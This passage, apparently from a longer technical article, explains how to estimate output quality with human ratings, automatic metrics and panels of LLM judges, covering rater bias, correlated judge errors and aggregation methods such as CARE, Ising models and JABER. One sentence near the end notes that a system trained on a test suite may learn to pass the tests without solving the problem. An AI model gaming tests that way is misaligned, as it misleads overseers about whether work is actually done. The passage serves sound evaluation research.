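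Asking workers to edit a summary until it was good, instead of rating it, lowered γ to 0.36, but an edit cost about $0.40 and a rating $0.15. By the formula, reaching the same relative precision without an automatic metric would cost about 1.8 times as much with edits as with ratings. The two would cost about the same only if the metric were perfect.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

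Both forms of the method correct the metric toward the human score. If the raters are biased, the correction leaves their bias in place.

Suppose the true quality in the example above is 0.60 and the raters overrate outputs by 0.08 on average. As the team adds ratings, the estimate converges on 0.68. If each rating is a yes or a no, 1,000 ratings alone give a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.71, which excludes the true value of 0.60. Adding a useful metric narrows the interval but does not move its center toward the true value.

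A metric that shares the raters' bias looks especially useful. In the earlier length model, the metric that shared the raters' bias toward length would reduce the number of ratings needed by about 69%, while the metric that ignored length would reduce it by only 8%, even though it measured quality much better.

The formula is still useful if Y is the result of an independent check instead of an ordinary rating. The estimate then converges on 0.60 in this example. The team can use the ordinary ratings and the metric to predict the check's results, so it needs fewer checks.

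### Nine judges worth two

Another possible remedy is to ask more LLM judges and take a vote. If their errors were independent, a panel would usually be much more accurate than its members. The variance of an average of k equally variable errors, with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between them, is the same as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, the errors correlated at 0.44. The nine judges were therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

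The other three tasks in the table test reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The last column shows Kohli's estimate of how accurate the vote would have been if the same judges had made independent errors.

| Task | Vote of nine judges | Best single judge | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
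| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

A team can't simply use the best judge, because identifying it requires correct labels. But the table shows that the vote gained little from the other eight judges. On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

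Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. Each of the three most similar pairs had judges from two different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

The labels for MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI come from the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings. This doesn't explain most of the correlation, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. However, when the judges make the same mistake as most annotators, their answer counts as correct, so these three tasks can't reveal errors that the judges share with people.

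Models also make similar errors when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some official answers may be wrong.

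Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The judge marks nine of the model's wrong answers as right because it gave the same answers itself, and marks five of the model's correct answers as wrong. The model then scores 64 instead of 60. For models stronger than the judge, the bias usually went the other way, because the judge rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself.

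Asking the same judge again can help even less than adding another judge. Yang and colleagues examined repeated judgments on LLMBar's adversarial examples, which are designed to mislead judges. Later judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong. Even if ten later judgments were independent and all supported the first choice, the odds that it was right would rise by only about 4%.

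### Methods that model shared errors

Several methods from 2026 try to estimate how judges' errors depend on each other and account for this when combining their verdicts. The methods differ in what the team must provide.

| Method | What it models | Correct labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Hidden influences on many judges' scores | None, or a small human-rated set | Quality is the strongest shared influence |
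| Ising models | How often pairs of judges vote together | None to fit, a small set advised as a check | Pairs of judges capture the dependence |
| JABER | Named biases that persist across checks | A few to calibrate it (16 in one test) | The biases are known and the final arbiter is more reliable |

#### CARE

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the variation that judges' scores share into several hidden factors. It treats the strongest factor as quality and the others as distractions such as length or style. With 11 to 20 small models as judges, the method reduced scoring error by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting, a figure that comes from one dataset. Simple averaging was already much better than voting on that dataset, and CARE improved on averaging by about 9%.

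On tasks with two possible verdicts, one of CARE's two versions beat all the other methods on five of six datasets. But a team without labels would have trouble knowing which version to trust. On SHP, a dataset of preferences between forum replies, one version was right 69.5% of the time, simple averaging 63.4%, and the other version 54.3%.

The assumption about quality fails when a shared shortcut is strong. In the length model, CARE's basic rule would identify length as quality. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the right factor. If the raters also favored length, this wouldn't help, and the examples would need labels from an independent check.

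CARE can reduce some failures that a majority vote misses. A majority of judges accepted an answer consisting only of the words "Thought process:" 67% of the time, while CARE never accepted it. CARE's false positive rate fell to zero for two of six such empty answers but stayed between 37% and 50% for the other four.

#### Ising models

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapted a model that physicists developed for magnets. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge j accepts an output and 0 otherwise, the log odds that the output is good are

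$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

Each $a_j$ is the weight of one judge's vote, and each $b_{jk}$ adjusts for two judges accepting the same output. If two judges tend to accept the same bad outputs, $b_{jk}$ can be negative, so the second acceptance adds little.

The researchers fitted the model to the votes of six judges without using correct labels. It was right 90% of the time on relevance (compared with 82% for a weighted vote), 79% on toxicity (compared with 72%) and 68% on summaries (compared with 61%). The summary result is the most useful here because the wrong summaries contained deliberately inserted factual errors, so the labels did not depend on what raters liked. But about half the summaries were wrong, so 68% is not far above guessing.

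Kohli is more pessimistic about better ways of combining votes. All but one of the established methods in that study closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the vote expected with independent errors. The exception was unstable, doing better on one dataset but worse than a plain vote on another. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit but did not test them, and Kohli's results and CARE's come from different tasks and judges.

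Neither CARE nor an Ising model can distinguish a good output from a bad one from verdicts alone if every judge accepts both. The two outputs have the same votes, so the model must give them the same probability of being good. It may correctly lower that probability for all the outputs that every judge accepts, but the size of the correction depends on the model's assumptions.

#### JABER

JABER, the method of Yang and colleagues, can collect new evidence. After each judgment, it estimates the probability that the current label is right together with the probability that a known bias is affecting the judges. It then selects whether to accept the label, request another judgment, get a new label, send the case to an arbiter or leave it unresolved, depending on the cost of each.

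The researchers calibrated JABER on 16 factual claims with correct labels, then tested it on 40 others. The judges received a background account that could be misleading, while the arbiter did not see it and searched for its own evidence. For a claim about the publication date of *The Hobbit*, the account was wrong by a day, and both the repeated judgment and the new label followed it. JABER estimated a 76% chance that the wrong label was right, but still sent the claim to the arbiter, which corrected the label.

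JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, and a version that ignored shared bias made one, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy. A sequence of checks planned in advance with JABER's own model of bias did equally well at the same cost. An arbiter with separate evidence corrected the *Hobbit* label, and JABER only decided when to consult it.

### Choosing the independent check

Sampling and correction both depend on the quality of the independent check, which can be fooled too.

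| Check | Main cost | How it can be fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the source and no time limit | Skilled time for every output | Errors in the source, mistaken beliefs that experts share, fatigue |
| Running a program on a full test suite | Writing the tests | Inputs and properties that the tests leave out |
| Results in use | Waiting, and harm to users | Faults that nobody notices, effects with other causes |

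Experts can judge almost any kind of output, but they are slow. At 15 minutes each, 300 checks take one expert 75 hours. An answer key saves time because it can be reused for many outputs, but keys contain mistakes. One reference answer in the data of Chaganty and colleagues gave 37 to 41 weeks as the time when a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move, which is far too late. Two systems gave the same answer and received a perfect ROUGE-L score, but the human raters correctly marked it wrong.

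Running code against tests is easy to repeat, and a confident tone or tidy layout can't affect the result. But the tests catch only the faults they check for. The insecure password function described earlier, for example, passed all its functional tests. A system trained on the test suite may also learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, so the team should keep some tests out of training.

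The results of using an output can reveal faults that no expert or test would have looked for, and they always concern outputs that someone accepted. But this evidence comes late, and people report only what they notice. Someone may also reverse a code change for reasons unrelated to its quality. Comparing randomly assigned groups of users can separate the effect of an output from other causes, as in the experiment with letters to smokers, but it takes more people and time.

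Two checks with different weaknesses can each catch some errors that the other misses. Suppose a team runs the full test suite on 300 programs that both signals accepted, and 12 fail. A security expert then reviews 50 of the remaining 288, chosen at random, and finds serious flaws in two. The tests rejected 4% of the sample, and the expert's review suggests that about 4% of the rest are also bad. The combined estimate is therefore about 8%, compared with 4% from the tests alone. The expert's part of the estimate is uncertain, since two in 50 is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.
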